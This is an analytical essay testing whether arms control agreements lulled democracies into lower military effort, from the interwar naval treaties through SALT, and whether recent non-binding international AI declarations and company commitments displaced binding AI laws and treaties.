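Team B's report for the CIA, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), accuses government analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The analysts had relied on satellites and listening devices, which helped them count missiles but not learn why Moscow wanted them. Team B gave more weight to Soviet doctrine and history. It concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority in all its forces, including nuclear weapons, and apparently believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It also argued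 that Soviet leaders saw détente and SALT as ways to compete more effectively with the United States. It warned of a "relatively short term threat" that might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

Team B could point to a real mistake. An official estimate in 1964 had found no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in long-range land-based missiles, but by the time of SALT I the Soviet Union had more of them. Analysts who had been wrong about that could also be wrong about whether Moscow would settle for equality.

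But Team B can't count as independent support for the committee. The organizers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, as the report acknowledges. Nitze belonged to both groups, and Pipes later spoke at a CPD briefing. The team had at most twelve weeks to read a great deal of material and write a draft, and its members admitted that the result had flaws. They were asked to consider Soviet aims, and did not try to judge whether the Soviet Union would achieve them.

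Their method also left little room for contrary evidence. Team B took bold Soviet actions, such as support for one faction in Angola, as a sign of growing confidence. It explained cautious behavior by saying that Soviet leaders were waiting for the balance of power to improve. Both explanations may be correct, but neither boldness nor caution is strong evidence for a theory that fits both equally well.

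The report nevertheless had an effect. Someone leaked it to the press shortly after Carter's election. Gil's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals* described press reports in January 1977 that the new official estimate had changed its view of the Soviet goal from parity to superiority, apparently in large part because of the outsiders. Gil's *A New Academic Debate* reported that some academics complained the exercise was biased. Pipes answered that Soviet leaders made clear they wanted "global hegemony".

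### The Soviet spending slowdown

Soviet military spending began to grow more slowly at about the time the committee was founded. In September 1978 Nitze said at Yale that the Soviet military budget was rising by 4 to 5 percent a year. The CIA later concluded that this had been true until 1976, when growth dropped to about 2 percent. Posner (1985), in *Soviet-CIA*, reports testimony by Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, that the main cause was stagnation in weapons spending. Over seven years, the budget would have grown by 36 percent at an annual rate of 4.5 percent, compared with 15 percent at a rate of 2 percent.

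American agencies argued for years about whether growth in Soviet arms spending had slowed. In 1983 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency saw no slowdown and estimated growth of 6 to 7 percent a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983). Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* reports that a confidential NATO study supported the CIA's view. The study also dated the slowdown to 1976 and found growth of less than half the rate Western governments had assumed. By 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency had joined the CIA in a report to Congress that put annual growth between 1974 and 1985 at 2 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

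These revisions count against the view that the Soviet build-up was accelerating. Team B had faulted government analysts for believing that economic limits restrained Soviet strategic forces, and had found no evidence that Soviet leaders were willing to cut the military budget to raise living standards. The slower growth suggests that something was limiting the budget, even though it was not a cut. Nobody in 1976, including the committee, could have known about a slowdown that was just beginning.

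Even in the years of slower growth, Gates said, the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles, more than 700 submarine-launched missiles and 300 bombers. It was spending 13 or 14 percent of its national income on defence, about twice the American share. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counted 7,900 additional Soviet nuclear warheads between SALT I and October 1984, 3,850 of them after the signing of SALT II. That is about 570 a year between the two treaties and about 720 a year afterwards. Putting more warheads on a missile is fairly cheap, so the part of the arsenal that worried Nitze most could grow faster while the budget grew more slowly.

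The evidence is therefore stronger for the committee's claim that SALT did not stop the Soviet build-up than for its claim about Soviet aims. Warhead totals show what Moscow was willing to build under the treaties, but not whether it was trying to gain superiority, keep up with American technology or keep its missile factories busy.

### Did Moscow become bolder?

Nitze saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as proof of his argument. The Soviet Union had sent its army outside the Warsaw Pact for the first time since the Second World War, as one might expect if its leaders thought the balance had shifted in their favour.

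*The Nitze Scenario* argues that, four decades later, a different explanation is the most convincing. On this account, Brezhnev acted out of desperation because he feared that a government friendly to the United States would take power on the Soviet border, and because NATO's decision that month to deploy new missiles in Western Europe had persuaded him that détente was dead anyway. The chapter also accepts that the SS-18s gave the Soviet Union a first-strike capability it could use for leverage in a crisis, and adds that no one can prove whether Brezhnev would have held back if he had been weaker, so it does not fully side with Nitze's critics.

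Other judgments of the committee tend to follow the writer's politics. The New York Sun's *Committee on Present Danger Is Being Revived*, an article about a third committee formed to campaign against terrorism, says the Cold War group is credited with hastening the Soviet Union's end. Powerbase's *Committee on the Present Danger* accuses it of drawing on an exercise that exaggerated the Soviet threat. Both could be true, since an exaggerated warning might still produce a policy that worked.

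The early 1980s offer a better test than Afghanistan, because Nitze and Team B had said in advance when the danger would be greatest. No American president surrendered a vital interest under a Soviet nuclear threat in those years. One possible answer is Rostow's 1978 statement to senators that the success of a policy is measured by the catastrophes that do not happen. But the MX, the new missile meant to help with the Minuteman problem, was not due before 1985. If the gap was as dangerous as the committee believed, it stayed open throughout the period, and Moscow never used it as Nitze had feared.

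## Whether arms control agreements lower military effort

The Committee on the Present Danger predicted that SALT would leave Congress unwilling to pay for the weapons the country needed. This is easier to check than a theory about Soviet intentions, because governments publish their military budgets. The record since the 1920s gives some support to the idea that agreements lull democracies, but much less than hawks usually claim. Most of the cuts hawks cite began before the agreement or had another obvious cause.

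### What would count as lulling

One testable version of the lulling claim is that after an agreement, a country's military effort falls below what it would have been without one, and by more than the agreement requires. Effort includes spending, the readiness of forces and the willingness to respond when the other side cheats. A treaty that bans new battleships will naturally reduce spending on battleships, so a country has been lulled only if it also reduces its effort on things the treaty still allows.

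Comparing budgets before and after a treaty is a poor test of whether the treaty lowered military effort. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on defence and is cutting that by 5 percent annually as it winds down a war. It signs a treaty, and four years later it spends $81 billion. The treaty seems to have cut spending by $19 billion, but spending would have fallen to the same level if the earlier trend had continued. If the country spends $90 billion instead, the treaty may have raised military effort even though the budget fell.

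Governments also tend to sign treaties when relations with a rival are improving, which is itself a reason to spend less, so a treaty may not be the cause of the cuts that follow it. Nor does a rise in spending after a treaty show that the treaty increased it, because spending might have risen more without one. For example, Kennedy wanted much of the underground testing in the 1963 safeguards anyway, so not all of it can be attributed to the treaty.

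### The 1987 study

The main study of the question is *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass 1987), which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned. It uses the history of past agreements to test common claims about what arms control does. Sean Lynn-Jones studied lulling and stimulating effects for the project. Looking for both was sensible, since a researcher who looks only for cuts will overlook the programmes that presidents promise to get a treaty approved.

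The *Foreign Affairs* reviewer wrote that, on the book's evidence, agreements had not lulled the United States into spending less on defence, "quite the contrary". They seemed to stimulate spending more than they discouraged it.

The sponsoring agency had no obvious reason to want SALT vindicated, since its director had published a paper very critical of SALT three years earlier. But the finding concerns American spending, so it does not show whether officials became slower to respond to cheating. There were also only a few superpower agreements to study, and the book came out in August 1987, before the large cuts at the end of the Cold War.

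### American spending around 1963, 1972 and 1979

Federal budget figures allow a rough check. The table shows American spending on national defence, adjusted for consumer prices. An index of military prices would change the exact amounts but not the general pattern.

| Fiscal year | Billions of 1972 dollars | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 73 | Last full year before the test ban |
| 1965 | 67 | First full year after it |
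| 1968 | 98 | Height of spending on Vietnam |
| 1972 | 79 | Nixon signs SALT I and the ABM Treaty |
| 1976 | 66 | Lowest point of the decade |
| 1979 | 67 | Carter signs SALT II |
| 1985 | 98 | Reagan's build-up |

Military spending fell by about 9 percent between 1964 and 1965, after the 1963 test ban, but two other causes explain the drop better than lulling does. President Johnson was holding the whole federal budget below $100 billion to get a tax cut through the Senate, and the government had already paid for much of Kennedy's missile build-up. By 1966 the Vietnam War had pushed spending above its 1964 level. Nobody can say how long the dip would have lasted without the war, so the treaty is weak evidence for or against the claim that arms control agreements lower military effort.

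Measured against the earlier trend, SALT I had no lulling effect on military spending in the United States. Real spending fell by 17 percent between 1972 and 1976, but it had fallen by 20 percent in the four years before the treaty. If it had kept falling at the earlier rate, it would have reached about $64 billion in 1976, slightly less than the country actually spent.

The baseline is open to challenge, however, because most of the earlier fall came from the withdrawal from Vietnam. The United States had about 536,000 troops there at the end of 1968, 157,000 at the end of 1971 and 24,000 a year later. Once they were home, the savings should have run out and spending should have levelled off, but it kept falling until it was about a tenth below its 1963 level. After the Korean War, by contrast, spending had settled far above its pre-war level.

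Inflation accounts for a good part of this second fall. Between 1973 and 1976 the government increased defence spending by 17 percent before adjusting for inflation, but consumer prices rose by 28 percent, so the increases Congress approved did not keep up with prices. Congress might have tried harder to keep up if SALT had not reassured it, but, as Kissinger pointed out, it had also been hostile to military budgets before SALT. The mid-1970s are still the period in which an American lulling effect is hardest to rule out.

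U.S. military spending shows no sign of a lulling effect after SALT II. It was flat when Carter signed the treaty and rose by almost half in the next six years. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's election explain most of that increase, so it is not good evidence that the treaty stimulated spending either.

In 1972 Nixon agreed to fund new submarines and bombers as a concession to the Pentagon, yet total defence spending kept falling. The bargain probably protected certain strategic weapons while other parts of the budget shrank. Looking only at the total would miss this, and looking only at the promised weapons would exaggerate how much the treaty stimulated military spending.

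### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

Hawks have long treated the period between the world wars as their best case against arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made Britain, the United States and Japan scrap battleships and stop building new ones for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936 and added limits on smaller warships. These deep agreements certainly lowered naval effort, but that does not establish whether they also lulled anyone.

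Nearly nine-tenths of the fall in British defence spending between 1919–20 and 1932 came too early for the Washington treaty to have caused it. Spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22, the financial year in which Britain signed the treaty, and then to £102 million in 1932. Prices also fell in the later years, so the real cuts in that period were smaller than these figures suggest. The cabinet had already given the armed forces a kind of false assurance in 1919, when it told them to assume that there would be no major war for ten years.

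The 1930 treaty is a better example of an agreement that may have done harm. The Admiralty had said that Britain needed 70 cruisers to protect its trade, but the government accepted a limit of 50. Ministers made this choice deliberately, even if it was a bad one. They knew the Admiralty's view and overruled it, partly to save money and partly to get along with Washington. The navy did not forget about battleships either, and began building two new ones on January 1, 1937, the day after the ban ended.

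The American record fits the lulling claim better, because the United States built less than it was allowed to. The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. Britain and Japan kept building them, while Congress authorized eight in 1924 and waited until 1929 to authorize fifteen more. Burns attributes this neglect to an older reluctance to pay for ships, and the later buildup supports him. In 1933 Roosevelt used public works money to start new warships, and in 1934 Congress authorized a navy of the full size the treaties permitted. Both treaties were still in force, which suggests that they had not caused the neglect. Supporters of a bigger navy used the treaty limits as a target, so the limits also had a mild stimulating effect.

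Michaela Dodge's August 2026 study for the National Institute for Public Policy covers the same years. She argues that the agreements helped democracies justify disarmament "that they wanted to pursue anyway", because of exhaustion after the First World War and then the economic crisis. This largely concedes that the agreements did not cause the disarmament. They may have made cuts easier by giving politicians an excuse, but the cuts would probably have happened in some form without them.

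Dodge's best interwar evidence concerns vigilance rather than spending. Germany announced that its battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons, the limit it had accepted. The true figure was 41,700 tons, or 19 percent more. When doubts arose, the Admiralty's director of plans answered that Britain's main safeguard lay "in the good faith of the signatories". He had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany, and Dodge suggests this made him reluctant to see violations. The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimates, and did not grasp the full error until well after the British sank the ship in 1941.

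This is false assurance among professionals whose job was to be suspicious. It may have had practical consequences, because Britain was then designing its own new battleships to the 35,000-ton limit. It is hard to say how much difference the truth would have made, since Britain had other reasons to keep to the limit, including its hope that other navies would do the same. Still, the case is evidence against the assumption that only the public can be lulled.

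### American restraint after 1972

Dodge mainly argues that the United States has repeatedly held back while its rivals have not. During the Cold War, she says, American officials believed in an "action-reaction" theory that American weapons caused Soviet ones, so American restraint would produce Soviet restraint. The ABM Treaty and SALT I applied this theory. The United States gave up a nationwide missile defence and, in her words, "consciously slowed" its nuclear programmes so that the Soviet Union could catch up and the two sides could reach a stable balance.

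The Soviet Union kept building after it caught up. By Dodge's figures, its strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. There was also substitution on the Soviet side. Dodge cites Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general who worked on arms control, as saying that the American push for the ABM Treaty was a "pleasant surprise" because it left Moscow more to spend on long-range missiles.

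Two American defence secretaries complained while in office that the Soviet Union had not matched American restraint. Donald Rumsfeld wrote in January 1977 that "restraint on our part (whatever its reason) has not been reciprocated". Harold Brown told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Brown overstated the point, because the growth of Soviet military spending had already slowed by then, although neither man could have been sure of that. More importantly, the quotations fit poorly with the claim that arms control lulled the United States, because both men, one serving a Republican president and the other a Democrat, were publicly saying that the danger was growing. Rumsfeld also left open whether arms control was the reason for the restraint.

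Dodge also conflates whether the other side reciprocated with whether a treaty caused the restraint by making people feel safer than they were. These questions have different answers. An official who knows that Moscow is building and holds back anyway, hoping to set an example, may be badly mistaken, but a treaty has not lulled him, because he chose the policy before there was one. Dodge traces the origins of the action-reaction theory to British naval debates before the First World War, and she describes Robert McNamara trying to explain it to the Soviet premier at a summit in 1967, five years before the ABM Treaty. By her own account, the mistaken belief came first and produced the treaty.

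She does make one claim that would count as lulling, quoting the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote that the United States and its allies considered SALT a success and that their military spending "declined steadily during the 1970s". For the United States, this is only half right, since real spending fell until 1976 and then held level. That fall had also begun in 1968.

The United States also probably held back less than Dodge believes. She writes that Soviet forces grew even as the United States stopped its nuclear build-up, but Miller found that the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980. The two claims are partly compatible, since the United States did not add launchers, and Dodge says it limited the accuracy and explosive power of its missiles to make them less threatening to Soviet silos. But it put many more warheads on the launchers it had, so it did not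 relax its military effort in any ordinary sense.

The closure of an American missile defence site is a better example for her case. After a 1974 amendment, the ABM Treaty let each side keep one site with up to 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota, but Congress voted to close it in 1975, the year it began operating. The treaty did not require this, so the closure meets the first part of the test for lulling. It probably fails the second, because Congress was not acting on a false belief. A hundred interceptors could not have stopped a Soviet attack with thousands of warheads, and even a strong supporter of the treaty later called a single site "too small to be of any real use". The treaty reduced American effort by more than its text required because it made the remaining effort pointless.

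Historians have also questioned the view that Washington was too trusting. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Nixon administration wanted several things from the ABM Treaty, including both a more stable balance and an American advantage. An essay in War on the Rocks says that as archives open, historians increasingly find that the United States used arms limitation to promote its own advantages. If so, some of what looks like naive restraint was an attempt to steer the competition toward areas where Americans expected to do well. Even if the attempt failed, it would not show that Washington was complacent.

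### Talks that hold spending up

Negotiations can raise or lower military effort before anyone signs an agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* complains that Congress tied its support for the MX missile to greater flexibility in the administration's negotiating position, and that this in effect gave Moscow "a veto" over an American weapon. On this view, talks can hold back a programme even if they never produce a treaty.

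Arms control negotiations can also increase military effort. Matthew Bunn, a prominent defender of arms control, concedes in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* (1990) that negotiation "often justifies new weapons as bargaining chips". A government can argue that it must build a missile in order to trade it away, and then keep the missile if the trade falls through. Bunn also notes that in 1990 the first Bush administration was resisting large cuts in NATO's forces until it had a treaty that required large Soviet cuts. The prospect of a treaty was therefore keeping Western forces bigger than they might otherwise have been.

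Bunn edited the Arms Control Association's magazine, so he had an interest in showing that treaties still mattered. His main argument is that treaties make restraint last. He writes that the two superpowers made a series of matching gestures in 1963 and 1964, and that only the one they put into a ratified treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, survived. Reagan could abandon the unratified SALT II with moderate political damage, but he could not undo the ABM Treaty.

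Hawks could accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because if treaties are hard to reverse, a democracy that has signed a bad one will be slow to rebuild its forces. Bunn regarded lower military effort as a benefit and wanted much more of it. The disagreement is partly about whether the threat had fallen, which it clearly had by 1990.

Two decades of arms control agreements had not lulled the United States into shrinking its arsenal. Bunn expected the country to have more than 10,000 strategic warheads after START, over twice as many as in 1968.

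### The cuts of the 1990s

American defence spending, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by about a third between 1989 and 1998. Several new treaties were also made in this period, so a simple comparison of treaties and spending would make the decline look like the best evidence of lulling on record.

The treaties mostly followed cuts in military forces and spending. Bunn wrote in the summer of 1990 that East and West were already cutting their forces without waiting for agreements, and that cuts in conventional forces were outpacing the talks. He cited the defence analyst William Kaufmann, who thought that sweeping new agreements could allow the United States to cut its defence budget nearly in half by 2000. The Bush administration wanted to limit the cuts to 2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over the decade, but the budget fell by about a quarter from 1990 to 2000. The collapse of the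 Soviet Union is enough to explain why it fell by more than the administration had planned, even though START II, the most ambitious nuclear treaty of those years, never came into force.

Dodge knows this, and much of her study is about what she calls the illusion that history had ended. She cites a 2008 Pentagon task force that found senior Air Force leaders had "devalued nuclear capabilities" after the Cold War. This was a real decline in readiness, but it came from a belief that great powers would no longer fight each other, which people could hold without a treaty.

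Dodge's most relevant example is a set of declaratory commitments rather than a treaty. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Moscow responded with similar promises. The United States eventually reduced its nuclear weapons in Europe by 97 percent from their 1970s peak. Dodge says at one point that Russia did not reciprocate and at another that it never fully carried out its promises. The second, more cautious statement implies that Russia took some action.

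Bush announced his cuts before he knew how Moscow would respond, so a Soviet promise cannot have lulled him into them. He took a deliberate risk, partly because he worried about who would control thousands of small Soviet weapons as the country broke apart and wanted Moscow to collect them. The promises could have lulled officials later, if they stopped checking Russia's compliance or put off a response because they assumed it was complying. This is more plausible, but it needs evidence about what those officials believed.

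Dodge's argument is weaker on nuclear testing. The US moratorium began in 1992, and President Clinton signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, although she says that testing stopped after he signed it. The hope of a treaty may have encouraged the moratorium, but the signing cannot have caused it.

### Slow responses to cheating

The hawkish case holds up best on how slowly governments act when they catch a violation. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration declared it a violation two years later, and Moscow did not admit it was one until 1989. In 2014 the State Department found that Russia was violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Washington took two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes, and did not leave the treaty until 2019.

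Dodge explains the delays by the governments' interests. Leaders who have praised a treaty do not want to tell voters that it has failed, and admitting a violation may oblige them to ask for more military spending. This explanation is believable, and it means that an agreement can weaken a country's response even when nobody is deceived. Officials knew about the radar and the missiles, so false assurance did not cause the delays, at least inside the government.

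However, the delays did not always lower military effort. Reagan announced his plan for a large missile defence in the same year that the Americans discovered the radar, and his defence budgets were rising steeply during the argument over it.

What the United States did after leaving treaties also helps show whether they had held it back. It withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, but Dodge complains that in 2026 the country still has only a limited missile defence, although President Trump has begun a larger programme. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and she writes that its nuclear forces of that range "remain non-existent".

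Dodge would answer that decades under treaties let skills and factories decay, and that the ideas behind the treaties persisted after the treaties ended. The first point is serious, because a country cannot quickly replace retired engineers. But the country has gone seven years without one treaty and twenty-four without the other, and it still has not built the forces she thinks it would have built without them. Cost, other priorities and doubts about whether the weapons would work must be at least part of the reason.

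## Whether international AI declarations take the place of binding rules

The main nuclear agreements of the Cold War were binding treaties, but most international agreements on AI since 2023 have been non-binding declarations. Critics complain that these declarations let leaders look active while they put off laws and treaties. This repeats the charge that symbolic agreements replace stronger ones, so critics have to show that a stronger measure was achievable and that a declaration prevented it.

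### What governments and companies promised

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. Each ended with a non-binding statement. The United States had launched a separate declaration on military AI in February 2023, and companies made their own promises at the Seoul summit.

| Text | Who joined | What they agreed to do |
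|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Check that weapons are lawful, test them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch systems off |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Identify shared risks, study them and develop national policies |
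| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, but not China | Cooperate on safety research and make national approaches compatible |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too dangerous |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Promote AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable |
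| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Cooperate voluntarily on spreading access to AI and its benefits |

The companies promised the most. Each said it would decide what level of risk was intolerable and, before the Paris summit, publish its plan for staying below that level. Each also said it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own limit, and several had published nothing by the deadline.

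AI summit statements are shallow, since it is hard to name a law or policy that any government had to change because it signed one. They did have some practical results. The Bletchley summit started a regular international scientific report on AI risks, and several governments set up institutes to test models.

The refusals to sign the Paris statement pose a problem for critics who argue that declarations take the place of binding rules. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity and did too little on national security, while US Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation. The Trump administration refused to sign even a weak statement, so signing weak statements can't be what kept it from regulating.

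If declarations do take the place of binding rules, at least one of these things should show up in the record:

- Officials cite a declaration as a reason not to legislate.
- Negotiators work on a declaration when they would otherwise have worked on a treaty or a law.
- A declaration replaces a stronger draft that had enough support to pass.

Even a seemingly clear example of a declaration replacing binding rules can mislead. An official who cites the declaration as a reason not to pass a law may have opposed the law anyway. A stronger draft is also weak evidence, because there is nearly always one that had no chance of being adopted.

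### The talks on autonomous weapons

The military talks have run longer than any others on AI. Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol could be legally binding. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

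France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017 as a middle course between a treaty and doing nothing. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed treaty negotiations, which the United States and Russia opposed. In December 2021 an American official rejected a treaty and told a meeting in Geneva that a non-binding code of conduct was the best way forward. The United States was openly offering a weak measure in place of a strong one, but it had already opposed a treaty for years, so the code looks like a result of that opposition.

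The declaration that the United States launched in 2023 was close to existing US policy. The Pentagon had issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and updated it a few weeks before the launch. The declaration does not stop the United States from changing that policy. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that President Trump signed a memo ordering the Pentagon to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days and the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

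The version that governments endorsed in November 2023 left out a passage from the first version that called on states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. This weakened the text, but neither version was binding, so no treaty was lost.

The American declaration does not seem to have drawn support away from a treaty. Austria and Belgium endorsed it and still wanted binding rules in 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists them with Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the seven countries that proposed formal treaty negotiations before that year's review conference. The UN General Assembly also passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, ten months after the declaration's launch. Small foreign ministries often send the same few specialists to every meeting, however, so the declaration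 may have taken some working time away from the treaty talks.

### The 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the treaty supporters' best chance in years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to finish a binding instrument by the end of that year. The month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

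About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced negotiators to cancel some formal sessions, and that they spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday, November 21.

The conference gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on possible elements of the instrument but not on its legal status, so the conference postponed the main dispute. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a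 missed opportunity.

The conference's consensus rule is enough to explain why it set aside a proposal for treaty negotiations and adopted something weaker. Three major arms producers opposed the stronger proposal, so it could not pass in that forum. The outcome looks like substitution, but it doesn't show that the 2023 declaration took the place of binding rules.

A treaty may be possible outside the CCW. Governments that could not get what they wanted there went elsewhere to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. According to InfoCom, some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to do the same for autonomous weapons. The new mandate could delay such a treaty, because governments that would prefer one that includes every state now have a reason to wait until 2028. If that happens, the promise of more talks will have displaced a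 treaty, which would support the critics' argument much better than the 2023 declaration does.

How much harm such a delay would do depends on who would join the treaty. Without the United States, Russia and Israel, it would mostly bind countries that have no plans for these weapons, so at first it would change little, like the Seabed Treaty. Its supporters would say that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among countries that refuse to sign. The mine ban offers some support for this view, since most countries joined it, but several European countries near Russia decided to leave in 2025 when they felt threatened.

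### Did companies keep their promises?

Voluntary commitments are more likely to take the place of law if companies keep them, because lawmakers can then reasonably ask what a law would add. The best evidence on whether they do comes from eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

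Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave and whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The researchers looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator they could confirm.

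The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 25 and Apple last with 4. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average on this was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments and had good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the signatories mostly don't build models, so they had few weights to protect.

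High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI may have tested its models because of the commitments, or it may have planned to test them anyway. Compliance with an arms treaty is likewise weak evidence that the treaty changed a state's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they had changed their behaviour. The White House set up no monitoring of this kind, so outsiders had to ask companies about their progress. In December 2024, for instance, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office to ask for a statement on the company's progress.

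The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have released a model as capable as the best existing one without the commitments applying to it.

Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can "give the illusion that the company is taking significant action". This would be false assurance, and lawmakers who shared the illusion might accept promises in place of binding rules. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that the risk is real. But several people who spoke to the newsletter Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* thought the companies' commitments were a good first step, because they were quicker than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

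The companies had said they intended to follow the voluntary commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Some compulsory rules followed in October 2023, when President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. The weaker voluntary commitments stayed in place, but they didn't cause the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised.

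### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Each signatory company agreed to do four things:

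1. monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking;
2. give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole system.

According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to do it. The outside assessments could require the most change. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, which leaves a company a lot of room to choose lenient ones.

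Congress had stronger proposals before it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a shorter bill by unanimous consent, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

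| | White House accord | Warner's bill | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | A federal board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release | Two outside audits a year |
| Reporting incidents to the government | Not among the four steps | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | Required for critical incidents |
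| Enforcement | None | Enforceable standards | Penalties of up to $1 million a day |

Some officials used the accord to deflect questions about legislation. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson would not commit to any bill and talked instead about the industry's "statement of principles". When reporters asked Trump why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Johnson's remarks come closest in the American record to an official citing a declaration as a reason not to legislate.

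However, binding federal rules were already in trouble before anyone signed the accord:

- September 14: Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).
- September 16: Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his argument that Congress should understand the technology better first.
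- September 16: The window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", wrote Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
- September 29, before dawn: Talks between Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill, reported Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators had been considering. It would have given companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop the release of dangerous models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, which made it harder to call the draft the stronger option overall.

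Cruz blocked Warner's bill later on September 29. He said it gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for independent judges and a solution to the "patchwork" of state laws. He also said he was still working on his own bill. Senators may have known that the White House was planning something, but none of Cruz's stated objections depended on it. On this evidence, the accord gave opponents of quick legislation another argument but did not cause their opposition.

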